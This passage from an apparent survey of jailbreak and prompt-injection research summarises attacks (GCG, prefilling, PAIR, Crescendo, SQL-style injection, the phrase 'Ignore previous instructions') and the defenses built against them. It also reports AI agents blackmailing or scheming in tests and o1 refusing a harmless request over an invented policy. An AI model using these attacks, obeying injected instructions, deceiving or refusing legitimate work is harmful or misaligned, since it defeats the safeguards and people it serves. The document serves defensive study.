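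Both defenses rely on an attack needing exact characters that no person would write. GCG attacks need them because of how GCG's search works, not because the fault in the model requires them. A fluent jailbreak passes the perplexity filter because, like a plain harmful request, it reads as ordinary text. Tests by Zeng and colleagues on persuasive prompts showed that smoothing does little better. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) rates character-level smoothing as only moderately effective against PAIR, whose prompts are readable, and notes that it makes ordinary answers worse. The paper proposes changing a prompt's wording while preserving its meaning.

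In 2026 a perplexity filter can still select suspicious prompts for further checks with little compute, a use that Jain and colleagues suggested. Smoothing requires an extra run of the model for every copy of the prompt, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that it can be added to any model without retraining. Neither method offers much protection against attacks written in ordinary sentences.

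### Refusals a few tokens deep

GCG's success raised the question of why one agreeable phrase should undo a model's safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that the training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2 began its reply to 96 percent of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues forced base models, which had received no safety training, to begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama-2 and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Google's Gemma. A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who open with a refusal rarely go on to help, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making that opening more likely.

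To check whether this shortcut occurs in real training, they compared trained models with their base versions on harmful answers, token by token. They measured the difference between the two models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. If training cuts the first number to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9, the harmful answer will almost never appear in normal use, but anyone who can supply the first token will get the rest 90 percent of the time. Some services and all open models allow this technique, called prefilling. Qi and colleagues traced the shortcut to the training data and rewards. People who write example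 answers do not start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal, and a model that always opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

Their remedy was to write the missing examples. Each consists of a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and then a refusal *r*. Further training minimizes

α · E[−log π(*r* | *x*, *h*<sub>≤k</sub>)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(*y* | *z*)]

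where π is the probability the model assigns, E is an average over examples, and the second term preserves the model's original answers *y* to harmless instructions *z*. Half of the time *k* was zero, as in ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number up to 100. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and used only 256 harmful examples. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-2 7B, in percent.

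| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, first set of requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, second set of requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, first set | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, another set | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model lost little usefulness. Its win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

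This is better evidence for a mechanistic description than the gibberish filters are, because the diagnosis was about the model, and the defense would probably have failed if the diagnosis had been wrong. The large gain against prefilling is unsurprising, since the new examples resemble it. But the examples contain no GCG strings or unusual sampling settings, and attacks using either became less successful too, as expected from the diagnosis. That expectation was only partly met for GCG, which still worked on nearly one request in five.

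A second defense came from the same diagnosis. Attackers can remove a model's refusals by training it further on harmful examples, and Qi and colleagues found that this training changes the first few tokens of the model's responses most. When they penalized changes to the first five tokens more heavily, attacks that trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples succeeded 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent without the penalty. The penalty only helps a company that runs the training service, since someone training their own copy of an open model can leave it out.

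For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack several defended models in longer conversations through a chat window. One of the defenses, DeRTa, also trained a model to refuse partway through an answer. The testers' success rate against it was at least 19.6 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

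*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a one-line prefill still removes refusals from small open models in three families. The vulnerable part of the answer also seems to extend beyond the first few tokens. Restoring the model's internal signal of harm during the first half of the answer brought refusals back to 42 percent, about as much as restoring it throughout. Restoring it only at the very start brought them back to 9 percent. The study attributes the effect of a prefill to a model's general tendency to continue text. That tendency is also the simpler explanation for the strong effect of "commitment" in the persuasion experiments.

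Training methods have improved as well. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged procedure that suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard preference training, and much of the gain came well past the start of the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead inserts the role tag that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at that tag separate harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than activations at the surrounding words do, and the separation improves as the answer gets longer. But both methods need the answer to become recognizably harmful, which some attacks prevent.

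### A direction for refusal

At each layer of a network, a token's activations are a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that moving a point along it makes the concept more or less prominent. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless requests and found one such direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Suppressing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

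Arditi and colleagues also tested how a GCG-style suffix affects this direction. They gave a small model, Qwen 1.8B, 128 harmful requests, each unchanged, with the attack suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The direction stayed prominent with the random suffix but nearly vanished with the attack suffix. They then examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction. Attention heads copy information between tokens. These eight normally draw on the words of the request, but with the attack suffix they drew on the suffix instead.

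A string that diverts a few attention heads from the request doesn't need to carry any message, whereas Zeng and colleagues suggested that a gibberish string might be a persuasive message only the model understands. But Arditi and colleagues studied one string on one model, and they warned that the direction might represent something like danger rather than refusal itself.

Later work confirmed that the picture was too simple. *Minionese* (2026) recounts that researchers in 2025 found families of directions that can each control refusal, and separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Strengthening any of these directions had similar effects: the model refused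 more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. A developer who only turned up refusal would therefore get a model like the one that refused to discuss yoga. In late 2026 researchers still use the original refusal direction for measurement. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares it with the activations of two open models on individual questions.

### Circuit breakers

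In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed disrupting the internal states that produce harmful answers rather than trying to improve refusals. They reasoned that attackers can vary their prompts endlessly, but every successful attack must make the model write something harmful. If the internal states behind harmful text are the same whatever the prompt, a defense that disrupts them should also stop attacks nobody has thought of yet.

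Their method trains a copy of the model on two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, mostly without the requests that led to them, so that the model's existing refusals do not interfere. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse well, refusals. Writing *a* for the original model's activations on a text and *b* for the copy's, the loss at training step *t* of *T* is

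*L* = *c*<sub>s</sub> · max(0, cos(*a*<sub>harmful</sub>, *b*<sub>harmful</sub>)) + *c*<sub>r</sub> · ‖*a*<sub>ordinary</sub> − *b*<sub>ordinary</sub>‖

with *c*<sub>s</sub> = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and *c*<sub>r</sub> = α*t*/2*T*. The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term therefore pushes the copy's activations on harmful text away from the original's until they have nothing in common, and then stops pushing. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. The weights shift over time, so training begins with disruption alone and ends with equal weight on both terms. A model trained this way tends to break off or produce nonsense when it starts to write something harmful.

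Zou and colleagues compared it with an earlier model trained specifically against GCG. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on versions of Mistral 7B. TAP is another attack in which a language model writes the prompts. The average covers nine attacks and the plain requests.

| Attack | Original | Trained against GCG | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
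| TAP | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

Training against GCG worked slightly better on GCG and much worse on every other attack in the table. It also lowered the model's score for ordinary answers from 7.60 to 6.00 out of ten, whereas circuit breakers lowered it only to 7.53. The two defended models also differed in other parts of their training, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap on PAIR and TAP is large. On Llama-3 8B, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1 to 3.8 percent, while refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent.

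These were the best results any mechanistic description had yet produced, and unlike the gibberish filters, circuit breakers generalized. But Zou and colleagues found that protection depended on how closely the harmful training texts matched the subject of the attack. They also tested a probe that left the activations unchanged and stopped the answer when it detected harm. Across five tests on Llama-3, the better of two probes let through an average of 6.8 percent of attacks, compared with 3.1 percent for circuit breakers. The attackers did not know about the probe, so 6.8 percent is a best case for the probe.

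Adaptive tests followed within weeks. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) examined an attack that feeds a model optimized numbers in place of words. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 9.6 and 15.7 percent for this kind of attack on their two models. A few simple changes raised the success rate to 100 percent. Only someone running the model on their own machine can use this attack, and they could remove its safeguards in other ways. The result therefore matters more as a test of the claim that no input can produce harmful states in the model than as a practical threat.

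### Conversations the model does not register as harmful

In the multi-turn tests, Li and colleagues gave each tester an ordinary chat window and up to 30 minutes per request. On Cygnet, a model that combines circuit breakers with related methods, the testers succeeded on 70.4 percent of 240 requests. In the original evaluation, no attack made of ordinary text had succeeded. On the plain circuit-breaker model, a successful attack took 14 minutes on average. Li and colleagues caution against comparing these rates directly with automated ones, because up to three people could try each request and human attackers could change tactics as they went. Still, the testers succeeded more often against Cygnet than against the plain circuit-breaker model, although Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better, so the automated scores did not predict which of the two would better resist human attackers.

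Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked inside the model to find out why multi-turn jailbreaks work. They used Crescendo, an attack that opens with harmless questions and moves toward the forbidden subject by referring back to the model's answers. An automated version succeeded in 54.2 percent of attempts on the Llama-3 circuit-breaker model, only slightly less often than on the original Llama-3.

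Bullwinkel and colleagues then trained probes to tell harmful answers from harmless ones in single exchanges, with more than 99 percent accuracy. They applied these probes to the final, harmful answers from five successful Crescendo conversations, keeping each answer's wording the same but varying how much of the conversation the model was given. With only the last exchange, the probes usually classed many of the answer's tokens as harmful. Adding one earlier exchange usually cut that share sharply, and with the whole conversation the probes classed most tokens as harmless.

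The circuit breakers relied on the assumption that harmful text produces the same internal state however the conversation reached it. This experiment contradicts that assumption. Zou and colleagues had trained the circuit breakers only on single exchanges and limited their claims to these. When a conversation builds up to harmful text gradually, the disruption never starts, because the state that should trigger it does not occur.

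Someone who thought of jailbreaks as persuasion might have tested long conversations sooner, since gradual escalation is a familiar way to win people over. But another result from Bullwinkel and colleagues counts against the intentional explanation of why escalation works. They pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, so the earlier answers no longer appeared as the model's own. The probes gave nearly identical readings, and the attack generally still succeeded. If the model had been trying to stay consistent with what it had said, the change should have made a difference. This test comes close to distinguishing a foot-in-the-door effect from simple continuation of a pattern in the text. It favors the second explanation, though it covers only five conversations and two versions of one small model.

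### How jailbreaks differ inside a model

Crescendo hides the harm from the model's internal signals, but not every jailbreak does. *JailbreakScope*, a paper by He, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, compared seven single-message attacks on five older Llama and Vicuna models. The researchers trained probes at every layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then applied them to jailbreak prompts. In the early layers, most jailbreaks looked harmless. In the last ten or so layers of Llama-2 7B, DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested fiction, and CodeChameleon, which disguises it as a coding task, still looked harmless. Prompts from PAIR and from AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak texts, looked harmful in those layers, even when the attack succeeded.

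He and colleagues also identified individual attention heads that push Llama-2 toward agreeing or refusing. The table gives the activity of the two most important heads, scaled so that the agreement head scores 1 on harmless requests and the refusal head scores 1 on harmful ones.

| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
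| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |

He and colleagues conclude that all seven jailbreaks weaken refusal and strengthen agreement, but their results for Llama-2 7B do not support this. GCG and PAIR strengthened the agreement head but left the refusal head as active as it is on a plain harmful request. GPTFuzz, which mutates jailbreaks written by people, mainly weakened the refusal head. The GCG result also differs from that of Arditi and colleagues, who found that the refusal direction almost vanished. They studied a different model and measured a direction to which many components contribute, so both findings may be correct, but neither shows what GCG does to models in general.

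Across the five models, prompts that the probe scored as more harmless also tended to shift the heads' activity more, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. In most of the exceptions, the model first refused and then answered anyway. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active during the opening apology and became inactive as the model began to help. An opening refusal therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing. He et al. propose monitoring both the probe and the heads throughout an answer, but they present this as a design, not a tested defense.

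Newer studies also find that jailbreaks cause the same failure in different ways. *HARC* (2026) measured harmfulness and refusal separately on models such as Llama-3.1 8B. A role-play prompt known as DAN left the harm signal active but suppressed refusal, PAIR suppressed the harm signal but left refusal active, and CodeAttack, which hides a request in code, suppressed both. According to a summary in *SpecCloak* (2026), *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) found a weakened link between recognizing harm and refusing under role-play. Findings on PAIR conflict, since its prompts still looked harmful in the late layers of Llama-2. PAIR writes a new prompt for every request and target model, so its prompts may work through several mechanisms.

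All of this work comes from open models, most of them small, and from the minority of attacks that succeed. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), about 10,000 attempts yielded only 378 usable successes on Llama-2 and 176 on Llama-3. The differences between attacks still matter when choosing a defense. *HARC* proposes tying the harm signal to refusal, so that the model refuses when the signal is present. That should help against DAN, where the signal is present but the model doesn't refuse. It should help much less against CodeAttack or a long Crescendo conversation, where the harm signal barely appears in the model's activations.

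## Training models to reason about their rules

If a model wrote out what the user was asking for in a disguised request before answering it, the model might recognize harm that would otherwise barely show in its activations. Reasoning models already write such text, and in 2024 OpenAI used it for a defense based on an intentional description, treating the model as something that can read a policy, weigh a request against it and decide how to respond.

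### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) traces both jailbreaks and over-refusal to two limits of earlier training. Models had to answer immediately, even in borderline cases, and they had to infer the rules from large sets of labeled examples. Some developers had used written principles to produce the labels, but they did not give the principles to the model.

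OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained only to be helpful. It takes prompts sorted by safety category and puts the relevant policy text in the system prompt. The model then writes its reasoning and an answer, and because it has the policy in its input, the reasoning refers to the policy. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. It then deletes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on what remains. If *x* is the request, *s* the policy, *R* the reasoning and *y* the answer, the training minimizes

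E[−log π(*R*, *y* | *x*)], with *R* and *y* generated from *x* and *s* together

where π is the probability the model assigns. The model must therefore learn to produce the policy-based reasoning from the request alone. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the grading model checks responses against the policy and supplies a reward. Nobody writes the reasoning or the answers by hand.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a user who wanted an untraceable way to take payments for a pornography site. The user wrote the request in ROT13, which replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along in the alphabet, and told the model not to print the decoded message. The o1 model decoded the text in its reasoning, wrote there that the user was trying to trick it, applied the rule against helping people break the law, and refused.

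### Results on jailbreaks and over-refusal

In o1's system card, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model without a reasoning step. The table gives the percentage of acceptable responses.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, harder set | 71.3 | 92 |
| Toxic conversations with real users | 94.5 | 98 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 92.4 | 94 |

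The last row comes from XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process. On requests that combine text and images, o1 answered 96 percent of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o answered 48 percent. However, o1 responded safely to 96 percent of the harmful ones, down from 99 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI also reports large gains on the jailbreak test StrongREJECT, which it scored using only the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques for each request.

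Most defenses gain safety by refusing more, so improving on both kinds of error is impressive. But o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training, so we can't tell from comparing them how much deliberative alignment contributed. The attacks also weren't adaptive. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed these jailbreaks against models without such training, so attacks aimed at the reasoning itself were to be expected.

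OpenAI also claims that the method generalizes strongly to situations outside the safety training. The ROT13 refusal may illustrate this for encodings, but it is weak evidence because it is a single example and o1 may have seen encoded requests in training. The intentional description clearly predicts generalization across languages, since someone who understands a policy can apply it in any language they speak. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) found that ordinary safety training in English alone did not make models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Reasoning may not close the gap by itself. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* reports that translating the reasoning in the training data helped. The post offers a plausible explanation, which is that a model trained on English reasoning has to reason about safety in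 an unfamiliar form when it uses another language.

### Training on reasons and training on refusals

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They trained two sizes of Llama-3.1 on 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 harmless ones. One version learned to refuse the harmful requests directly, while the other learned to reason about each request, assess whether its reasoning was safe, and then refuse. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

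| Attack | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Jailbreak Chat prompts | 45.5 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| SelfCipher | 58 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Request in the past tense | 50 | 17 | 40 | 19 |
| Persuasion | 92 | 44 | 72 | 38 |
| PAIR | 96 | 68 | 94 | 58 |

Both kinds of training worked on plain requests, but reasoning training generalized much better to attacks absent from the training data. Wang and colleagues' mechanistic explanation is that a stock refusal is so easy to learn that the model can rely on superficial features of the request. In the refusal-trained model, the activations for unfamiliar attacks were mixed in with those for harmless requests, while in the reasoning-trained model nearly all were separate.

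They also argue that the refusal-trained model already had the knowledge it needed. When they sampled 64 answers to each persuasive prompt and judged the model by its best answer, the attack's success rate on the 8B model fell from 92 to 32 percent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refused at random one time in twenty would refuse at least once in 64 tries about 96 percent of the time.

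A test with PAIR better supports the view that the model applies rules. Wang and colleagues noticed that most successful PAIR prompts invented a role or scenario, so they placed a guideline about this before each request. PAIR's success rate fell from 68 to 14 percent on the smaller reasoning-trained model and from 58 to 4 percent on the larger one. The same guideline made no difference on the smaller refusal-trained model and lowered the rate on the larger one only from 94 to 84 percent. But the researchers wrote the guideline after studying the attacks it was meant to stop, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

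Wang and colleagues also compared their method with circuit breakers, which disrupt the activations behind harmful answers, on the same version of Llama-3 8B. Persuasion attacks succeeded 32 percent of the time on the original model, 26 percent after reasoning training and 4 percent with circuit breakers. Harmful requests phrased in the past tense succeeded 21, 6 and 2 percent of the time. A defense designed from a mechanistic description therefore did better on both attacks, and the gap was wider on persuasion, where one might have expected reasoning to help most. The comparison covers only fixed, single-message attacks, and circuit breakers did badly in longer conversations with human attackers.

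### When plain refusals work better

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from reasoning about a policy. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B and Deepthought 8B, a small reasoning model, on 500 harmful requests. Some versions learned to give a fixed refusal, others to reason from a detailed policy, and others to reason from a few simple rules with example cases. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded using one of Zeng and colleagues' persuasion techniques.

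| Training | Llama-3, PAIR | Llama-3, persuasion | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Fixed refusal | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Detailed policy | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Simple rules and cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |
| Rules and cases, reinforcement learning | 20.4 | 8.1 | 76.2 | 23.0 |

Fixed refusals beat reasoning from a detailed policy in every column. They also made the models refuse many more harmless requests, presumably because all 500 training requests were harmful and nothing taught the models when to help. The version with reinforcement learning answered slightly more of XSTest's harmless requests than the original models, 89.1 percent against 88.0 for Llama-3 and 91.2 against 88.8 for Deepthought. Reasoning therefore did more to preserve helpfulness than to stop attacks, at least on Deepthought.

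The reward in that version was −1 for complying with a harmful request, 0 for a bare refusal, and +1 for a refusal with any reasoning. Jin and colleagues did not grade the reasoning, because they found it was generally sound whenever the model refused.

Jin and colleagues also put the detailed policy in the prompts of models they had not trained and told them to reason about it. Deepthought became more resistant, but on Llama-3 8B the success rate of PAIR attacks rose from 44.4 to 78.3 percent and that of persuasion attacks from 19.4 to 62.3 percent. Someone who thinks of the model as reading and following rules would not have predicted this increase. Jin and colleagues suggest that the long policy drew the model's attention to the dangers it listed and away from others.

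### Teaching reasons for other kinds of behavior

Anthropic has made the most direct comparison between training models on reasons and training them on behavior, but it studied misconduct by AI agents, not jailbreaks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took the harmful action 22 percent of the time on average.

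They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, which only lowered the rate to 15 percent. Then they generated new responses under a system prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed that prompt before training. The assistant behaved well in all of these examples too, but it also tended to explain its values. Training on the best set of these responses lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1 percent.

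Training on 3 million tokens of ethical advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. In the advice data, users asked about their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave a considered answer, so the model never saw an AI facing a dilemma of its own. The model trained on this advice also scored better on a broader assessment of misbehavior. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19 percent. This makes it harder to credit the reasons alone, since the better answers may have differed in other ways too.

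By "reasoning," Kutasov and colleagues mean the explanation the user sees. These models did not use a separate reasoning step, so training on reasons can change behavior without hidden deliberation before the answer. The researchers also think training directly on the attack makes sense for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, so their results don't imply that developers should always teach reasons instead. Anthropic has since proposed adding a stage that trains a model on documents explaining its rules and the reasons for them, before training it on examples of good behavior.

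OpenAI has applied deliberative alignment to scheming as well as jailbreaks. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that training on a policy against scheming cut the rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. Some of that drop may have come from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

### Does the written reasoning make the decision?

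A model generates its reasoning as text, which then becomes part of its input. The model can learn to imitate the form of a careful decision without the content controlling what it does, and an attacker can put forged reasoning in a prompt. Wang and colleagues saw the first problem in an early version of their model. In one answer, it described its draft as extremely harmful, gave it a safety score of zero and then wrote the harmful answer anyway. They fixed this by training the model to state that a low score requires a refusal. o1 made the opposite error, according to OpenAI's system card. When asked for a study plan for a university application, it reasoned that this would be a form of cheating and refused, citing a policy that did not exist. After training, the real policies are not in the prompt, so the model has to generate any rule it cites.

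In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested how much the reasoning matters in four open reasoning models. They trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning, before the model had written anything informative. The probe predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 percent, where guessing would give 50. Knowing only which token came first was almost useless for prediction.

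A probe can detect an early leaning that later reasoning might still reverse, so Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at different points and sampled eight answers from each. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the fraction that are refusals. This is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about what a 95-to-5 split would give. The text often seemed to switch between helping and refusing, but about 74 percent of these switches came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

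Turning reasoning off left the usual decision unchanged on 70 to 97 percent of requests. Where reasoning did change the decision, it made three models more willing to help with both harmless and harmful requests, and the fourth more cautious with both. Ri and colleagues then examined several published methods for improving safety reasoning. Most of the reduction in successful attacks came with more over-refusal, and the models showed no more real deliberation than before.

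Reasoning can still matter despite these results. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that were trained on harmless reasoning tasks and then reasoned their way into answering harmful requests without any attacker. Their reasoning lowered the internal measure of how harmful a request seemed, and a small amount of safety reasoning in the training data largely prevented this. A model that decides early may also have learned its policy well, just as an experienced clerk may see that a form is invalid before looking up the rule.

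The main reply to the objection is that reasoning models still resist ordinary attacks better. o1 outperformed GPT-4o, and persuasive cues affected the reasoning models in the Wharton studies less than the older one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence because they varied the training but kept the starting model the same. Their results show that training on reasons can help, but they don't show that the model uses those reasons when it decides.

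### What the success supports

The intentional description clearly suggested deliberative alignment, since the method gives the model a policy to think about, which would make no sense for a parser. But the defense could have worked even if that description were wrong. Unlike a stock refusal, a written explanation varies with the request, so the network has to detect what the request is about to predict the explanation. This mechanistic account also predicts better generalization and less over-refusal, without assuming that the model holds beliefs or acts for reasons.

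Researchers could test the two accounts by training two models on equally detailed text about the same requests. One text would explain which rule applies and why, the other would only describe what the user is asking for, and both would end in the same decision. If the two models resisted new attacks equally well, the benefit would come from the detail rather than the reasons. If the first model did better, and changing a rule in its prompt changed its decisions accordingly, the results would support the intentional description more strongly. Until such a test is done, developers have good reason to train models on written policies, but much weaker reason to think that a model's stated reasoning causes its refusal.

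## Prompt injection described as a parsing error

A prompt injection often contains only requests that a model's safety training allows. As Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a request to transfer fifty dollars is harmless when the account holder types it but an attack when it appears in a stranger's web page. Distinguishing the two requires identifying where the text came from, and many engineers concluded that the model had no way to do this. They described the failure as a kind of parsing error that programmers had already fixed in databases.

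### A name borrowed from databases

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a text into French. The text contained instructions to ignore that request and write something else, and the model followed them, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack "prompt injection" after SQL injection.

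SQL is the language in which many programs query databases. Suppose a website looks up visitors by gluing the name they type into a command:

`select * from users where username = '` + name + `'`

If a visitor types `anna`, the database receives `select * from users where username = 'anna'` and returns Anna's record. But a visitor can also type `'; drop table users;`, and then the database receives

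`select * from users where username = ''; drop table users;'`

The database parses the visitor's quotation mark as the end of the name, looks up a user with an empty name, and then runs the next command, which deletes the whole table. A visitor named O'Brien can break the query without any malice, because the apostrophe ends the name after the first letter.

A parameterized query sends the command and the username to the database separately. The database first parses the command, `select * from users where username = ?`, with the question mark holding the username's place. It then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a username. If the visitor typed `'; drop table users;`, the database searches for a user with that name, finds none, and deletes nothing. This defense doesn't require anyone to recognize an attack, because the command is parsed before the input arrives and no input can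 change its structure.

Willison hoped for a version of GPT-3 that would accept instructions and data as separate inputs in the same way. A reader soon pointed out that a GPT-3 model for editing text already did this and still obeyed instructions in the data. Four days after the first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison quoted an engineer's objection that database fixes work by correcting syntax errors, but a language model has no formal syntax to correct. Willison added that a defense that worked 99 percent of the time would fail as soon as somebody found the remaining 1 percent. By April 2023, Willison thought the two-input solution was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on existing architectures. The British cybersecurity agency has since rejected the database analogy. Several research teams tried to separate the two inputs anyway.

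### Marking the untrusted text

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft changed the text the model read without changing the model. They called their method spotlighting and tried three versions. Delimiting puts symbols at the start and end of a document, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey any instructions between them. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so that the whole text is marked. Encoding converts the document to base64, which a capable model can read.

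Hines and colleagues wrote 1,000 documents that each contained an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 summarized these documents, a warning in the system prompt barely helped. Delimiters cut the attack success rate from around 60 percent to about half that, datamarking cut it to 3.1 percent, and encoding cut it to zero. On a question-answering task, the success rate with datamarking was 8 percent for GPT-3.5 and 1 percent for GPT-4. Datamarking didn't measurably harm performance on ordinary tasks, but encoding made GPT-3.5 much worse at them, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for stronger models.

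They also considered an attacker who has read the system prompt and copies the marker. A developer can counter this by choosing a new marker at random for every request. If the marker has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, a forger has one chance in *N*<sup>k</sup> of guessing it, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. But the calculation only covers attackers who need to forge the marker.

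Hines and colleagues at Microsoft said they did not clearly understand why spotlighting worked. They compared prompt injection to a weakness in early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices, so people who could imitate the tones made free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Spotlighting still puts instructions and untrusted text in the same channel, and the researchers saw no straightforward way to give current models a second one.

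*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examined a version of spotlighting that inserts a special token every eight characters. It found that this version works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger the attack, which suggests that the marks may not work by labeling the text as data. If so, spotlighting is more like the random-perturbation defenses against GCG than like a parameterized query, because it only damages the attack, and an attack that survives the damage still gets through.

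### Training the boundary into the model

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet et al., 2024) applies the database fix more literally. An application supplies its instruction and its data separately, and an ordinary program called the front end joins them with reserved tokens. The front end also deletes any text in the data that would become one of those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one such string can join the text on either side into another. This half of StruQ resembles a database driver, and an attacker cannot change how it behaves through persuasive wording.

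The model also has to learn to treat the text after a marker as data. Chen and colleagues trained base versions of Llama and Mistral on ordinary tasks, adding a second instruction to the data in up to half of the examples. The target answer always responded only to the first instruction. Some of the added text also included a fake answer and fake delimiters, as though the model had finished its first task and should start another.

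They tested the result on 208 inputs, with an injected instruction to print one fixed word. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 12 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
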